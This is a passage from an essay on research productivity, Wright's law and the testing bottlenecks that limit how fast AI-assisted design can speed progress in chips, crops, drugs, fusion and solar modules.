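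Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. This estimate was unchanged when the study appeared in a journal in 2020. The estimate depends on which companies' research is included, and ranges from a factor of 8 with the narrowest industry-wide count to 26 with the broadest.

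They found the same trend in several other fields:

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times |
| US maize yields | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times |
| US wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 times | 12 times |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9 times | 5 times |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 times | 25 times |
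| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | 41 times |

For the crops, the table counts only research on better seeds. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the fall in research productivity for maize to a factor of 12, and productivity for cotton rises. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted approvals, which treats minor and major drugs alike. For heart disease, they measured effort by the number of published clinical trials.

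They also looked at individual American companies, where the data are less reliable but the sample is broader. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of them. According to Nintil, a blog on science and technology, a 2020 study applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

These results don't show that the fields were close to physical limits. In 1971 the smallest features on a chip were about 10 micrometres wide, or tens of thousands of silicon atoms, so chips had enormous room to improve, but each doubling still took more research than the last.

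The trend also doesn't show where the limit is. The research needed to keep up Moore's law doubled about every ten years, so a designer with a thousand times the effort could in theory continue it for another century. Physics would stop the trend long before then, because after a century the density would have doubled 50 more times and each transistor on a flat chip would have to be far smaller than an atom.

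### Criticism of the falling productivity of research

How much each researcher appears to achieve depends on the unit used to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady exponential growth need not be the natural standard. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Even if that took 25 times as many researchers, each would add more than a million times as much density as a researcher in 1970. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

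Proportional growth is the right measure for headroom, though, because headroom is a ratio. A user who wants a chip twice as good as today's doesn't care that earlier doublings added fewer transistors.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They tracked the patents of all American companies over 45 years and examined the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth, which Bloom and colleagues had combined. Patents per unit of research input had risen. Companies whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in output per worker, and this link had stayed fairly steady. But the part of that growth not accounted for by patents had declined.

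If that is right, something other than a lack of ideas is slowing the economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets are to blame because innovative companies face greater barriers to selling their inventions and winning customers from rivals. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that a large supply of artificial researchers would be the right remedy if low output per researcher were the main constraint, but would help less if the constraint lies elsewhere.

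Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. A company can split one invention into several patents, or patent minor changes to block its competitors, so a rising count may not mean that engineers are having more ideas. This problem has little effect on Bloom and colleagues' result for chips, because they measured transistor numbers directly. It affects their figures for companies and the whole economy more.

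VoxEU's *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find* defends the original finding by comparing research to drilling for oil in increasingly difficult rock. It accepts that people may just have hit a hard layer, and that AI could lead to decades of ideas that are easy to find, but considers history a safer guide. History is a weaker guide here than usual because all the figures come from a period when people did the research and the number of researchers could grow by only a few per cent a year.

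### Wright's law

The cost of a product can keep falling after its efficiency has levelled off. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. The general form, known as Wright's law, is

C = C₁ × n^(−b),

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C the cost of the nth and b a constant. A fall of 20 per cent per doubling corresponds to a b of 0.32. For solar modules, whose price has fallen by 26 per cent per doubling, b is 0.43, so a tenfold increase in the total shipped cuts the price by 63 per cent.

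Silicon's efficiency limit restricts how much power a square metre of solar module can produce, but not how cheaply manufacturers can make it.

However, the cost of materials sets a rough lower limit on the price of solar modules. A module that is 25 per cent efficient delivers 250 watts per square metre in full sunlight. At 9 cents a watt, a square metre sells for about $22, which has to cover the glass, silicon, metal and frame. Prices can't keep falling by 26 per cent per doubling unless designers use less of these materials or find cheaper ones.

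Each doubling of cumulative production also takes longer once an industry stops growing. If manufacturers have made 100 units and produce 20 a year, they need 5 years to double the total, then 10 years, then 20. Progress per year then slows, although Wright's law still holds and no physical limit is near.

It isn't clear that production itself causes the fall in cost. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested several formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law made the best forecasts, but a formula in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. Output usually grew exponentially, which makes the two formulas hard to tell apart. A superhuman designer could bring the savings forward if costs fall because engineers have better ideas, but would have to wait for factories to produce things if costs fall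 because workers learn by making them.

### What held back particular fields

Some of the slow periods in the fields already described have fairly clear causes:

| Slow progress in | Main obstacle | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes, before 1993 | A missing idea, and computers too weak for Gallager's codes | Turbo codes, then faster computers |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication, 1990–2026 | A missing idea | A proof by an AI model |
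| Loss in solid glass fibre, 1985–2024 | Scattering in the glass | Hollow cores, which took decades to make well |
| Use of amorphous metal in transformers | Cost and supply | Little so far |
| Use of perovskite tandems | Durability, which takes years to test | Tests still too short |

In both of the fields where an idea was missing, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, which may be why AI systems have had such clear successes there. When DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025, it also reported a new way of assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Another AlphaEvolve program made an important part of the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. These figures, which are the company's own, suggest that automated search can still find gains in systems that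 skilled engineers have already tuned, but that the gain for the whole system can be small.

Better calculation can restart progress on physical machines, but most of the delay can remain because the machines still have to be built. A stellarator is a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a twisted magnetic field. Early stellarators leaked too much heat. In the 1980s, German physicists used computers to search for magnetic fields that would leak less. Their search made Wendelstein 7-X possible, with coils too complex to design by hand. The project won approval in 1996, but building the machine took nearly two decades, and it produced its first plasma in December 2015. In May 2025 it set a record for fusion performance in long plasmas, sustaining that performance for 43 seconds.

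Drug development is similarly divided between design and testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug against it. This work took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. Results from a 71-patient trial appeared in June 2025. Each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, and larger trials were still needed.

### How a better designer could need fewer tests

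Skill can reduce the number of tests even when it can't shorten any of them, which partly answers Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence. Suppose one of 1,000 equally plausible designs works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 attempts on average. If the designer can devise tests that each eliminate half of the remaining candidates, ten are enough. If each test gives only a yes or a no, no designer could average much fewer than ten, for the same reason that sorting by comparison has a lower bound. Better theory helps by shortening the list of plausible designs before testing starts.

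A laboratory can also save time by spending more money. If it builds all 1,000 designs and tests them simultaneously, it finishes in the time one test takes but pays for 1,000 tests.

Automated laboratories speed up both approaches. In July 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described one that makes quantum dots in a flowing liquid. It changes the ingredients continuously and takes a measurement every half second, without waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as their earlier method in the same time. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for making protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots carried them out in six rounds, and the companies put the resulting cost of making the protein at 40 per cent below the previous best.

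Both laboratories worked on reactions that finish within seconds or hours. A solar module that has to last 25 years is much harder to test, and adding robots doesn't make it age faster, so engineers speed up ageing with heat. By a common rule of thumb, the speed of a chemical reaction doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so 1,000 hours at 85 °C would correspond to 64,000 hours, or about seven years, at 25 °C. This works only if the module fails in the same way at both temperatures. A designer who understood exactly how perovskites break down would know when to trust such a test, and could learn in six weeks what would otherwise take years.
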